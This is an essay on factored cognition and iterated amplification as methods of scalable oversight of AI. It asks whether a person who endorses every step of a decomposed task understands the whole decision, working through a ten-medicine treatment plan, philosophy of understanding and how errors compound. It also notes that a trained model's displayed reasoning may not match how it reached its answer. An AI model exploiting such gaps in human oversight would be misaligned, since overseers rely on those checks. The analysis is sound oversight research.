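# Whether understanding each step of a factored task yields understanding of the whole decision

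## Factored tasks and the question they raise

Task decomposition means splitting a large problem into smaller ones, solving those, and combining the results. Auditors do this when they go through a company's accounts entry by entry, and a transport ministry does it when it asks one office what a railway would cost and another how many people would ride it. A problem split this way is a factored task. Each part, judged on its own, is a step, and the rule for combining the results of several steps into a larger result is a joining rule. A joining rule can be as simple as adding up a column, but combining the results can also be most of the difficulty, as when the minister has to weigh the railway's cost against the number of passengers.

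In AI safety research, decomposition is a method of supervision. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes it as a core strategy for scalable oversight, the search for ways people can keep supervising AI systems whose work is too large or too difficult for them to judge directly. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed the idea, illustrated the difficulty in an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In his example, an AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse it because they do not understand it and permanently give up much of what such a system could do for them. Decomposition seems to offer a way out by breaking the argument into thousands of pieces, each simple enough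 for a person to check.

A person endorses a step when they examine it and judge it to be right. It is much less clear whether someone who has understood and endorsed every one of the many steps in a decision also understands the decision itself, and could answer for it by giving reasons when others demand them.

Programmers already face this question in practice. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), as reported in Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review that work instead of writing it line by line, so the people responsible for the software know a growing share of it only as reviewers.

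### Fifteen minutes and a hundred copies

Factored cognition is an extreme form of decomposition, covering any way of solving hard problems through many small, mostly self-contained contributions from people or models who do not see the whole problem. The non-profit research organisation Ought ran a project on it, and Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment.

In 15 minutes with a computer, a person can answer questions that require looking up facts, doing calculations and weighing considerations, but not questions that require learning an unfamiliar branch of physics. Suppose this person has 100 assistants who are copies of them, equally able and motivated. Each copy also has 15 minutes to work, but runs so fast that its answer comes back at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. In the next round, each assistant also gets 100 assistants, and the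 rounds can continue. More generally, amplification means letting a person or a model answer harder questions by delegating subquestions to copies or assistants.

With one round, 101 workers think for 15 minutes each, or about 25 hours in total. With three rounds, a little over a million workers think for about 250,000 hours, which is around 126 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. The person at the top still has only 15 minutes and reads at most the hundred answers that come back directly, out of about a million.

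In a talk in May 2018, Ought described how real people could work like this. Every question gets a workspace with one person, who can write an answer, make notes on a scratchpad, or send out subquestions, each of which opens a new workspace for somebody else. A budget limits how far the tree of workspaces can grow. People see nothing of the work in other workspaces except the question they receive and the answers that come back to them. This is a context limit, which restricts how much of the whole task, or how much time, one contributor gets. Material too long to pass along, such as a book, is shared as a reference that contributors can open where they need it. Ought pointed out that a contributor working this way will often just apply an instruction to each item on a list, without knowing or caring what the instruction or the items are about.

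The 15-minute limit exists because someone who thinks about a problem for a month develops hunches and half-formed concepts that observers can't inspect and engineers can't use to train a model. Under the limit, contributors have to write down everything they pass on to one another. This leaves a full record of those exchanges, but in a large tree no single person will have read all of it.

### Iterated amplification and its ideal limit

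Nobody can run such a tree at full size. Even if each round of amplification only doubles the number of workspaces, *n* rounds produce on the order of 2ⁿ, and automating nine actions in ten would not make running the full tree feasible. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a way to get the benefit of the large tree while only ever running a small one.

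The procedure starts with a human expert, H, and a model, X, that at first answers at random. Given a question, H delegates by thinking of a helpful subquestion, putting it to X and reading the subanswer. After doing this a fixed number of times, H uses the subanswers to decide on an answer to the original question. H together with the copies of X is slower than X alone but, if the delegation helps, gives better answers. This composite is the overseer, meaning the person, alone or with assistants, whose judgement is to guide the system. In the next step, distillation, the researchers train X to produce directly the answers that the composite reached by delegating. The cycle then repeats, with the improved X as the assistants.

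In the first rounds X returns nonsense, so H can answer only what H could have answered alone. X learns those simple answers. H can then break a slightly harder question into pieces that X can manage, X learns the answers to these harder questions, and the process repeats with still harder ones. Because human time is expensive, another model learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines the results, and this model produces most of the training data.

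If all goes well, the finished model approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of H would have answered. Christiano and colleagues discard the decomposition as a by-product of training, and they expect that the procedure inside the trained model will generally not mirror it. They count this as an advantage, because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than treating it as a whole. It also complicates any attempt to understand the model's answers. A person who wants to see reasons can ask the model for one more round of subquestions and subanswers and may find each of them convincing, but the model may have reached its answer another way.

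Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes where the process would end under ideal conditions. A model M is trained repeatedly to imitate Amp(M), a human who answers questions with access to M. With unlimited data, model capacity and training time, M would come to answer exactly as the human with M's help would, and further training would change nothing. This fixed point is called HCH, a recursive name that stands for "humans consulting HCH". Because M imitates a human who consults M, HCH is equivalent to a human who consults a human who consults a human, without end. They form an immense tree of people who each have little time and can delegate to further copies. No one can build HCH, but it serves as a standard of comparison because it is the limit the training aims at.

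Christiano and colleagues tried out the training loop on five algorithmic tasks. One concerned a permutation, a fixed way of shuffling 64 items, and asked where a given item ends up after some number of shuffles. For 13 shuffles the decomposition is to ask where the item is after 6, then where an item starting from that position is after 6 more, and then to look up a single further shuffle:

σ¹³(x) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x)))

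The other tasks were to work out the value of a variable defined through a chain of other variables, sum a function over all inputs that fit a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and find the root of the tree containing a given point. The model learned all five almost as fast as a comparison model trained on the correct answers, though with about twice the computation per question. The comparison model needed tens of millions of correct examples. Iterated amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the expert, depending on the task, because breaking a problem down is easier to learn than solving it. Accuracy dropped a little with each level of depth, since each correct answer requires several correct answers at the level below.

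The expert in these experiments was a program into which the researchers had hard-coded a decomposition for each task. The 2018 results showed that the loop can be stable and efficient when a good decomposition is available and every joining rule is exact. The researchers stated that the results do not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. The experiments also did not test whether a person who approves the steps understands the result, because no person looked at any steps.

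Christiano and colleagues argued that, for realistic problems, the copies of X do not have to cooperate efficiently. If ten copies do even slightly better than one, the model has something to learn from, and human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting interests that the copies would not have. Their worked example is a city comparing two designs for a transit system. The question splits into usefulness, cost and risk. Usefulness splits again into the needs of particular groups of passengers, the likely capacity and the frequency of delays, and cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. There is no equivalent of the permutation formula for combining the answers, so somebody has to decide how much a shorter wait is worth and which risks are acceptable. Christiano and colleagues hoped that the model would learn these value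 judgements along with everything else, and that in time it would also help combine the answers.

### What the factored cognition hypothesis states

Discussions of such schemes can easily conflate three claims that need separate support. The capability claim is that factored systems can solve hard problems. The trust claim is that people have good grounds to rely on the answers. The understanding claim is that a person who has followed the steps therefore grasps why the answer is right, well enough to explain it and to say what would change it.

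None of these follows from another. A system might solve most of the hard problems it receives but fail badly on a few, with nobody able to tell which. Such a system would be capable but wouldn't deserve much trust. Passengers have excellent grounds to trust an aircraft's navigation, though most of them don't know how it works. Someone may also understand every answer a system gives because the system can only handle easy questions.

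The factored cognition hypothesis is a claim about capability. In its simplest form, it is the claim that HCH returns the correct answer to every question. It does not require anyone to understand that answer, even the person at the top of the tree. Another version applies to debate, a related scheme in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Under this version, every correct answer has a tree of supporting statements whose endpoints the judge can verify. This adds a human check, but the judge examines only one endpoint of one branch in a debate, and the hypothesis does not require the judge to understand the whole tree.

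Ought's research questions had the same scope. The organisation asked whether factored cognition could match one person working for a long time on essentially all important tasks, and whether, with a large enough budget, it could outperform every other systematic approach. Its test problems seem to require one person to think for a while. Examples include a mathematical puzzle whose solution comes to someone in the shower the next morning, and an exercise from the middle of a textbook that a reader can solve only after learning concepts through many earlier exercises. Experiments with people have since given mixed results.

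Objections to the hypothesis also usually concern which problems a tree of people can solve. *Intuition*, an essay on factored cognition, quotes one from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. The mathematician Ramanujan would hear a very hard problem and give the answer at once, and when people asked how he had found it, he could say only that he had asked himself what the answer should be. Such flashes of insight do not look decomposable, and if some problems can be solved only this way, a tree of people with 15 minutes each will not solve them. That may be a serious difficulty for the hypothesis, but a complete reply to it would not settle whether understanding each step yields understanding of the whole decision. Ramanujan's case shows that even one person can find the right answer and be able to say very little about why it is right.

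Proponents have been cautious about how much trust factored cognition justifies. Ought contrasted systems that engineers train only on results with systems whose reasoning people supervise as it happens. In a supervised system, any bad outcome would have to come from a sequence of steps that people had endorsed. Ought called this "far from a guarantee" of good behaviour, but a much better starting point. In later notes on the talk, it added that factored cognition is a research question about whether complex tasks can be decomposed, and is not by itself a method for making AI systems do what people intend. Distillation is a further reason for caution, because someone has to verify that the fast model does what the slow tree would have done.

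Hubinger explicitly separates capability from trust. In his account, whether HCH is aligned (roughly, whether its answers serve what people want) depends on which humans are in the tree and what policy they follow. Whether it can solve hard problems depends on whether people can always break a task that is too hard for them into easier ones. He assesses each of his eleven proposals on two criteria for alignment and two for whether the system could compete with others in cost and performance, but not on whether a person understands the system's answers.

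So the understanding claim has to come from somewhere else, probably from the vocabulary. In its 2022 primer, Ought describes systems built on "human-understandable task decompositions". The adjective applies to the decomposition, and may well be true of each piece. This can easily lead readers to think that people must also understand an answer made entirely of such pieces. Yet Ought also defined its project as composing contributions from agents "who don't know the big picture". Both descriptions can be accurate, and together they leave open whether anybody has the big picture and whether a person could get it by going through the pieces.

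### A treatment plan in forty-one judgements

In a medical example, an older patient has several illnesses and a proposed treatment plan of ten medicines. Each medicine has three checks: whether it is indicated, meaning that the patient has a condition it suitably treats; whether the dose is right; and whether the patient is free of contraindications, such as an allergy or failing kidneys, that would rule it out. A sub-conclusion about each medicine follows from its three results, and a verdict on the plan follows from the ten sub-conclusions.

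| Level | What someone has to judge | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Check | This medicine is indicated; its dose is right; nothing contraindicates it | 30 |
| Sub-conclusion | This medicine is acceptable for this patient | 10 |
| Verdict | The plan is right for this patient | 1 |
| Total | | 41 |

The joining rules are simple. A medicine is acceptable if it passes all three of its checks, and the plan is right if all ten medicines are acceptable. Applying these rules doesn't require the kind of value judgement that complicates the transit system.

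Forty-one people could do this work under a context limit, each with one question and the few facts needed to settle it, which is factored cognition in Ought's sense. A pharmacist who confirms the dose of the fourth medicine would never learn what the other nine are, and the person who gives the verdict would see ten short answers and no patient record. Alternatively, one doctor could go through all 41 judgements in an afternoon, and understand and endorse each one. This second arrangement is much more favourable to the understanding claim, because the same person has at least considered every step.

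In the doctor's case the three claims are easy to tell apart. The capability claim is true if the procedure reaches the right verdicts, including on plans that no single check would settle. A hospital that has followed up several thousand such verdicts and found very few bad ones has grounds for trust, and would even if each of the 41 judgements came from a different stranger. The patient's daughter asks why her father is taking these ten medicines together, and which of them the doctor would stop first if his kidneys got worse. The understanding claim is that the doctor's 41 endorsements are enough to answer her.

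## What it means to understand a decision

Someone who says they have gone through the ten-medicine plan and it is fine may mean that they endorse its steps, that they have good grounds to rely on the verdict, that they understand why the verdict is right, or that they are ready to defend it to the patient's daughter. People easily assume that each of these brings the next, but each can be true without the one after it.

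### Endorsing, trusting, understanding and answering

Endorsement is the easiest to achieve. A pharmacist who looks at the dose of the fourth medicine and judges it right has endorsed that step, even if he judged it carelessly. This gives him almost no grounds to rely on the plan, since he doesn't know what else is in it. A doctor who endorses all 41 judgements can still lack good grounds for the verdict, for instance if she looked up every dose in a handbook that its publisher has since withdrawn.

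A person justifiably trusts a conclusion when they have good grounds for relying on it, and those grounds can be unrelated to the reasons for the conclusion. A hospital manager who knows how well earlier treatment plans turned out can reasonably rely on the next one, even if they can't name any of the medicines in it.

A recent mathematical proof is an extreme case of trust without understanding. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow in three dimensions, can develop a singularity, a point where the velocity becomes infinite, in finite time. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) reports that about ten thousand software agents produced the proof in 88 hours. The text is 166 pages long, and its certificate is 616,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every inference. When Gamburd wrote,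 shortly after the release, nobody had publicly claimed to have read the whole text. Mathematicians had excellent grounds to believe the theorem, but perhaps none of them could say why it was true. No person had endorsed each step either, so people can trust a result without endorsing its steps or understanding it. Gamburd contrasts this with a related result that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had reached a few weeks earlier, also with machine assistance. Buckmaster explained its main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call.

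Answering the daughter's question about her father's kidneys requires understanding why, which means grasping how the reasons for the plan support it. Suppose four of the ten medicines are safe at their present doses only while his kidneys filter blood fast enough, and the doctor correctly consulted the same laboratory figure in each of those four checks. If the doctor understands the plan, she knows that four of her sub-conclusions depend on one number, and which would fail first if it fell. But she may never have noticed this if she only did the checks one at a time, even though she missed no fact that any check required, because the shared dependence shows only when the four are compared.

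Answerability also depends on being in a position to give others the reasons, so understanding alone isn't always enough. If the patient has asked the doctor to keep one diagnosis from his family, the doctor may understand the plan completely and still be unable to tell his daughter the reasons for it. A medical student who has worked through the file may understand the plan equally well, but the student doesn't owe the daughter an explanation. Theories of responsibility differ on what else answerability requires.

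### Descartes on chains and Poincaré on order

The worry that a person can understand every step of a task without understanding the whole is about four centuries old. René Descartes's unfinished treatise on method, *Rules For The Direction of The Mind*, recommends something close to decomposition, reducing obscure propositions step by step to simpler ones and then retracing the steps upwards. Descartes distinguished intuition, the clear grasp of something simple in a single act of attention, from deduction, in which thought moves along a chain of such acts. Someone who has followed a long chain knows that the last link connects to the first without seeing all the links at once. They only need to remember that each link joined the next, which is why Descartes said that deduction gets its certainty from memory.

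In Rule VII, which deals with weak memory, Descartes observed that if he learned how a magnitude A relates to B, B to C, C to D, and D to E, he would not thereby see how A relates to E, and could not work it out unless he remembered all four relations. For example, if B is twice A, C is three times B, D is half of C, and E is four times D, then E is 2 × 3 × ½ × 4 = 12 times A. Each of the four relations is trivial, but none of them alone gives the 12. His remedy was to run through the relations repeatedly in one continuous movement, until he passed from first to last so quickly that he left hardly anything to memory and seemed to see the whole at once. He warned that leaving out a single link destroys the certainty of the conclusion. He also conceded that some inferences draw on too much material for anyone to take in at once, and that an orderly enumeration must suffice in those cases.

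Rule XI repeats the example and adds what Descartes considered the chief advantage of the exercise, which is that reflecting on how simple propositions depend on one another makes a person better at new problems. He illustrated this with a series in continued proportion, where each term is the same multiple of the one before, such as 3, 6, 12, 24, 48. Given 3 and 6, continuing the series is easy. Given only 3 and 12, finding the term between them is harder, because it has to fit both neighbours (√(3 × 12) = 6). Given 3 and 24, two terms are missing and the problem is harder again. Given 3 and 48, three are missing, but the problem can be split into easier ones. One finds the middle term first, √(3 × 48) = 12, and then the term on either side of it. Someone who has only checked that each number is double the last has no reason to notice this. The person who chooses a decomposition may therefore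 know something about the whole that a person checking the pieces does not.

For Descartes the obstacle was mainly memory. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré doubted that memory could explain much, because his own was too poor for chess. In *L'Invention Mathématique*, a chapter of *Science and Method*, he described how he would see the danger in a move, consider several others, then forget the danger and play the move after all. He also could not add without mistakes, yet he didn't get lost in long proofs. He explained that a proof consists of inferences placed in a certain order, and that the order matters much more than the inferences themselves. A person who sees the order at a glance need not fear forgetting an inference, because each one takes its place without effort.

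Elsewhere in the same book Poincaré asked whether understanding a proof means checking that each of its syllogisms is correct, a question the mathematics educator Anna Sierpinska also starts from. He thought that most people also want to know why the inferences come in the order they do. The treatment plan has a design rather than an order of inferences. Five of the ten medicines might all keep a failing heart going while another relieves an itch. Each of the six passes the same three checks and counts equally towards the verdict, so a person can confirm everything without seeing what the plan is mostly for.

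Philosophers of mathematics still use a distinction of this kind. *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (2022) separates local grasping, which is recognising that each step is valid, from holistic grasping, which often involves seeing an argument's large-scale structure and how it relates to what is already known. The two usually go together, but they can compete. An expert may find an outline more compelling than a longer account whose details obscure the strategy. This is a problem for factored tasks, because the usual way to make steps easier to check is to split them into more, smaller steps. If a hospital split the 41 judgements into 400, people would probably get each one right more often but find it harder to see the plan.

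### Is understanding an ability or a kind of knowledge?

It is less obvious what a person gains by seeing the whole decision. Someone can know one fact without knowing much about related ones. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who opens their eyes knows that it is raining but may know very little about why it is raining or what rain is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* reports a common intuition that understanding requires more than this. Philosophers disagree about whether that means simply having more knowledge.

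The philosopher Alison Hills (2016) thinks that understanding why something is so takes more than correctly believing that it is so for a certain reason. The person must also grasp the relationship between the reason and the result, which she describes as having it under their control, a kind of practical know-how. They can explain the result, infer it from the reason, and do the same in similar cases. Her account also applies to decisions that weigh values, if moral understanding is a kind of understanding why. *The Object of Moral Understanding* (Dishaw, 2024) finds that most recent work assumes this and quotes Hills as an example.

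Suppose a cardiologist tells a nurse that the sixth medicine, a blood thinner, is in the plan because of the patient's irregular heartbeat. The nurse has good reason to believe her, so he now knows why it is there. But he may not know that an irregular heartbeat lets clots form, or that a clot can cause a stroke. He then couldn't say whether a patient whose heart was irregular in some other way needed the medicine. On Hills's account, he knows why the medicine is in the plan but does not yet understand why.

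Sliwa's *Understanding and Knowing* defends the opposing view, reductionism, which holds that understanding is just knowledge, so philosophers need not posit a further mental state. Palmira's *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding* states her thesis precisely, as the claim that a person understands why something is so if and only if they have a sufficient amount of knowledge why it is so. On this view, the nurse has too little of that knowledge, and if he is told about clots and strokes, he will at some point understand. A reductionist can also accept that people who understand can do things that others can't, because those abilities may be just the ones it takes to know a correct explanation. Palmira himself rejects reductionism, arguing that knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

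Hills and Sliwa give different explanations of why a doctor could know all 41 judgements and still be unable to answer the daughter. On Hills's account, the doctor may have all the information but lack the ability to get from the kidney figure to the four medicines, and more information may not give her that ability. On Sliwa's account, she must be missing some knowledge, presumably that four sub-conclusions depend on the same figure, and the remedy is to tell her. The hospital could do this by adding that fact to the file as a forty-second judgement.

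Many such additions would be needed. Ten medicines form 1,023 groups of one or more, and the medicines in any group might all depend on the same fact about the patient. Nobody will write a sentence about each group in advance. A doctor who understands the plan works out the sentence she needs when somebody asks. Sliwa could reasonably reply that people know many things they have never spelled out, and that a doctor who can answer at once already knew the answer. But the two views are then hard to tell apart in practice, because the only way to find out whether she has such unspoken knowledge is to see what she can do.

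### Four tests of understanding

Feeling sure that you understand something is poor evidence that you do, and Hills says that people can think they understand when they don't. Four tests measure performance instead. Both sides can use them, because on Hills's view the abilities they test are part of understanding, and on Sliwa's view success is evidence that a person knows enough.

One test of understanding is whether a person can explain the result in their own words, without the file. A doctor who can only recite thirty checks fails it. Researchers in mathematics education draw a similar line for proofs. *Que révèle l'activité de validation de démonstration circulaire sur la compréhension* (2026) summarises a 2012 model by Mejia-Ramos and colleagues that separates local from global comprehension. The local component covers words, symbols, sentences and the role each sentence plays in the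 deduction. The global component covers strategies such as summarising the proof and extracting its essential idea. Buckmaster's half-hour on the telephone is an example of passing the test. The test can mislead, because people can memorise an explanation, and some experienced clinicians choose well but explain badly.

Another test of understanding is whether a person can say what would change the result, as the daughter's question about the kidneys requires. They must answer without repeating the whole procedure. Anyone who can follow the rules could, given the file and enough time, redo all 41 judgements with a lower kidney figure and report which ones changed. That person would answer correctly without understanding how the plan depends on the kidneys.

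Finding a planted error tests understanding of the whole decision only if the error lies in how the steps are combined. A wrong dose in a single check tests how well someone judges steps. Poincaré thought that mathematicians seldom go wrong within a syllogism, and that the danger comes when they later reuse its conclusion as a premise, having forgotten exactly what it meant, and substitute a slightly different proposition. A tester can plant this kind of error deliberately. For example, one sub-conclusion might find the blood thinner acceptable for a patient in hospital, where nurses take blood every day, and the verdict might then rely on it for a patient who lives alone at home. The checks are all correct for the hospital, but the verdict wrongly applies them to the patient at home. Someone who misses the error may just be tired, and someone who knows there is one to find will read more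 suspiciously than usual.

The remaining test is whether the doctor can handle a similar new case. Descartes remarked in Rule III that memorising other people's proofs never makes people mathematicians if they can't solve the problems they are given. The tester could give the doctor a second patient with the same illnesses who once had a bleeding stomach. A competent doctor might write a good plan for this patient from general training alone, without understanding anything about the first plan, so the tester should ask her which parts of the first plan still apply and why.

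### The step-by-step argument

With these distinctions in place, the understanding claim can take the form of an argument with four premises.

1. The person judges each step correctly.
2. The steps and joining rules contain everything that bears on the decision.
3. Whoever understands the steps and joining rules understands the result.
4. Whoever understands the result can answer for it.

The conclusion is that a person who has endorsed every step can answer for the whole decision. For this to follow, the person must also understand the rules for joining the steps. And because premise 1 is about judging steps correctly while premise 3 is about understanding them, the argument has to assume that someone who judges a step correctly also understands it. This is usually a fair assumption for small steps, which is part of the reason for making them small. But Ought expected that contributors would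 often apply an instruction to a list without knowing what either was about, and they could be right every time without understanding the steps.

Each premise can fail separately in the treatment plan. If the doctor misreads a dose, she has judged a step wrongly, and premise 1 is false. If two of the medicines are safe alone but dangerous together, the thirty checks don't cover everything that bears on the decision, and premise 2 is false. Premise 3 fails for the doctor who never noticed that four medicines depend on one kidney figure. Premise 4 fails, at least as far as the daughter is concerned, for the doctor who has promised the patient to keep a diagnosis secret.

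Premises 2 and 3 call for different remedies, though they are easy to confuse because in both cases the person has gone through all the steps and still missed something. If a fact is missing from the steps, the hospital can add a check for it, but if the facts are all there and the doctor doesn't see how they relate to each other, another check may only give her more to read.

How independent premises 2 and 3 are depends partly on whether Sliwa or Hills is right about understanding. On Sliwa's view, someone who knows everything that bears on a decision has little left to learn about why it is right, so premise 3 nearly follows from premise 2. The exception is how the steps depend on one another, and a defender of the argument would have to say whether "everything that bears on the decision" includes this. If it does, very few factored tasks will satisfy premise 2. On Hills's view, premise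 3 can be false no matter how complete the steps are.

### Why the joining rule is not one more step

If a person has seen the parts of a decision but not how they combine, writing down the rule for combining them and asking the person to endorse it as a further step cannot strengthen premise 3. *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short comic dialogue that Carroll published in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1895, explains why. The dialogue received no replies during Carroll's lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi's 2017 introduction of the same title, but philosophers of logic now consider it a classic.

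The Tortoise has Achilles write down a fragment of Euclid, in substance this:

- (A) If two things both equal some third thing, they equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle both equal some third thing.
- (Z) Those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept that Z follows, and he challenges Achilles to use logic to force him to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then needs D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants D as well, and asks for E. Some months later they have reached a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

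The doctor could get into the same position. She endorses the ten sub-conclusions and the sentence "if all ten medicines are acceptable, the plan is right". The verdict is not among these eleven sentences until she draws it, and writing down a rule for drawing it only adds a twelfth. An extra worker in a factored task can examine the joining rule, but somebody then has to combine that worker's answer with the others. Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, drew the moral that learning to infer "is learning to do something", and that people cannot sum up the proper application of rules in further rules.

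Examining a joining rule is still worthwhile. Carroll's C is a truth of logic, whereas the doctor's rule is a medical generalisation that might be false for this patient, and a person can check it as a claim in its own right. But no further endorsement can replace applying the rule.

The dialogue is a limited objection to premise 3. It shows that someone or something must draw the conclusion, but not that drawing it takes insight. A spreadsheet that shows "plan right" when ten cells contain "acceptable" has combined the results without Carroll's C as an extra row. So the doctor may well meet the Tortoise's challenge by applying the rule and reaching the verdict, and still not know how the plan depends on the kidneys. The dialogue does count somewhat against the idea that understanding is just having enough true statements. But Sliwa isn't committed to that idea, since a person can't know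 that Z holds because of A and B without having connected them.

### One endorser or many

Premise 1 refers to "the person", which fits the doctor who makes all 41 judgements in an afternoon but not 41 people who make one judgement each. In both cases somebody endorsed each step, and a hospital could truthfully report that competent staff had approved all 41. But only in the first case did one person endorse all of them. The fact that somebody endorsed each step therefore doesn't imply that one person endorsed every step, although the converse implication holds.

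The step-by-step argument applies to none of the 41 endorsers, because each of them, like the pharmacist with the fourth medicine, satisfies premise 1 for only one step. If four strangers each knew one of Descartes's four relations, none of them could run through the chain until it seemed a single thing, however good their memories were. If the group as a whole understands the plan, then the group, rather than a person, would have to answer the daughter.

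The person who gives the verdict is the best candidate for understanding the whole decision. That person has applied the last joining rule and has the ten sub-conclusions, though only as reports from others. Hills also argues, and Sliwa denies, that one person cannot pass understanding on to another just by telling them. If Sliwa is right, sufficiently full reports could give the person who delivers the verdict an understanding of the plan. On either view, ten answers of "acceptable" would contain too little information.

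A person can also turn the second arrangement into something like the first by reading the whole record afterwards and endorsing each step. At a minute per step, this takes 41 minutes for the treatment plan. Reading the little over a million workspaces in Ought's three rounds of amplification would take more than eight years of full-time work, and by the end the reader would have forgotten most of them.

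Using copies of the same person as workers, as Ought's thought experiment does, makes no difference to whether anyone understands the whole decision. The copies have the same abilities and would endorse the same things, but each remembers only its own 15 minutes. Similarly, a doctor who makes the 41 judgements on 41 different days, remembering little from one day to the next, counts as a single endorser. But when she gives the verdict, she has no more of the plan in mind than a stranger with ten short answers would.

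## Errors and hidden flaws among steps that look right

Premise 1 of the step-by-step argument assumes that a person judges every step correctly. A competent doctor who compares one dose with one patient's weight will almost always get it right, but someone who is very reliable on each step can still be likely to make a mistake somewhere in the whole task.

### Forty-one judgements at 99% each

Suppose the doctor gets each judgement right 99% of the time, and a mistake in one judgement makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. Her chance of getting all 41 right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 41 times:

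0.99⁴¹ ≈ 0.66

About one plan in three will therefore contain a wrong judgement. If she is right 99.9% of the time, the chance that every judgement in a plan is right rises to about 96%. A single wrong judgement can make the verdict wrong.

Real mistakes often come in clusters. A doctor at the end of a night shift may make four in one plan and then none for a month. For the same average reliability, this clustering leaves more plans free of error than independent mistakes would. If we don't assume independence, we can only say that 99% reliability per step gives between a 59% and a 99% chance of an error-free plan. The chance is 59% if no two of her mistakes fall in the same plan, and 99% if they all fall in the same 1% of plans.

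Splitting the work more finely helps only if the steps become easier in proportion. If the hospital turns the 41 judgements into 400 and the doctor is still right 99% of the time, her chance of a flawless plan drops to about 2%. To get back to 66%, she would have to make only about one mistake in a thousand judgements. To have a 90% chance of no mistakes in the million workspaces of Ought's three rounds of amplification, contributors would have to err only about once in ten million times.

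The hospital could instead have three people make each judgement and go with the majority. If each person is right 99% of the time and they err independently, at least two of them will be wrong about three times in 10,000 (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³). The chance that all 41 results are right is then about 98.8%, which is better than with one person who is right 99.9% of the time.

This gain depends on the checkers making different mistakes. If all three learned their doses from the same faulty handbook, they will sometimes agree on a wrong answer, and the vote will confirm it.

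| Who makes each judgement | Wrong results per 10,000 | Chance that all 41 are right |
|---|---|---|
| One checker, right 99% of the time | 100 | 66% |
| One checker, right 99.9% of the time | 10 | 96% |
| Three checkers at 99%, erring independently | 3 | 98.8% |
| Three at 99% who make a tenth of their mistakes together | 12 | 95% |
| Three at 99% who make half of their mistakes together | 51 | 81% |
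| Three at 99% who make all their mistakes together | 100 | 66% |

Adding checkers does not correct the mistakes they share. If they make half of their mistakes together, even a hundred checkers leave the chance at about 81%. A hospital that tested the checkers one at a time would not notice the problem, because each is right 99% of the time whether or not they share mistakes.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared panels of people with panels of language models. The panels read debates between AI systems about little-known developments in science and technology, then chose between two statements. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of the human panels from 45.8% to 65.3%. No method of voting or discussion significantly improved the accuracy of the language model panels, even as the number of judges grew.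 Shared blind spots among the models would produce this result, though the experiment did not isolate the cause.

### The preface paradox

Someone who knows these figures is in the odd position that Makinson (1965) described in *The Paradox of the Preface*. An author has written a long book and believes each statement in it, or would have taken it out. But readers found mistakes in all the author's earlier books, so the author writes in the preface that this one must contain some too. Both attitudes seem sensible. Yet if the statements are s₁ to sₙ, the author believes every one of them and also believes that they are not all true, and these n + 1 beliefs cannot all be true.

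Makinson tentatively answered that "it is rational to believe each of these" can mean either that each belief, taken singly, is rational or that the whole set is. The example shows only that each belief is rational. He accepted the unwelcome consequence that the author's beliefs as a whole are not rational and that the author ought to change some of them, though nobody can say which.

Degrees of confidence remove the contradiction. A doctor can be 99% sure of each of 41 judgements and 66% sure that all of them are right. With 400 judgements, she should bet heavily against the plan being flawless while still being 99% sure of each one. She cannot move freely from accepting each judgement to accepting them all. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), Makinson counted the unreliability of that move among the paradox's lessons and allowed that inconsistent beliefs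 can be rational. He partly rehabilitated the move as a "lossy" rule. In the doctor's case, each judgement she adds can lower her confidence that all of them are right by up to one percentage point.

The doctor may therefore have enough evidence to endorse each step but too little to endorse the claim that every step is right, which premise 1 requires. For a long task, a careful person who has endorsed every step should often still doubt premise 1.

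### How a chain of a million steps came out right

Early attempts to have language models work in small steps ran into this difficulty. The research collective EleutherAI gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, arithmetic expressions with nested brackets. When the model had to answer at once, it was right 15% of the time at the lowest depth of nesting, 4% at the next and 2% at the third. When it worked outwards from the innermost bracket and wrote down every intermediate line, it scored 66%, 39% and 17%. Decomposition helped a lot at every depth, but accuracy still fell quickly as the nesting deepened. It fell even faster, from 22% to 6% to 1%, when each calculation branched into several others. EleutherAI thought the individual steps had become too hard for the model, which increasingly lost track of the brackets.

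*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports completing a chain of more than a million steps without a mistake. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. The leading models of the time could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

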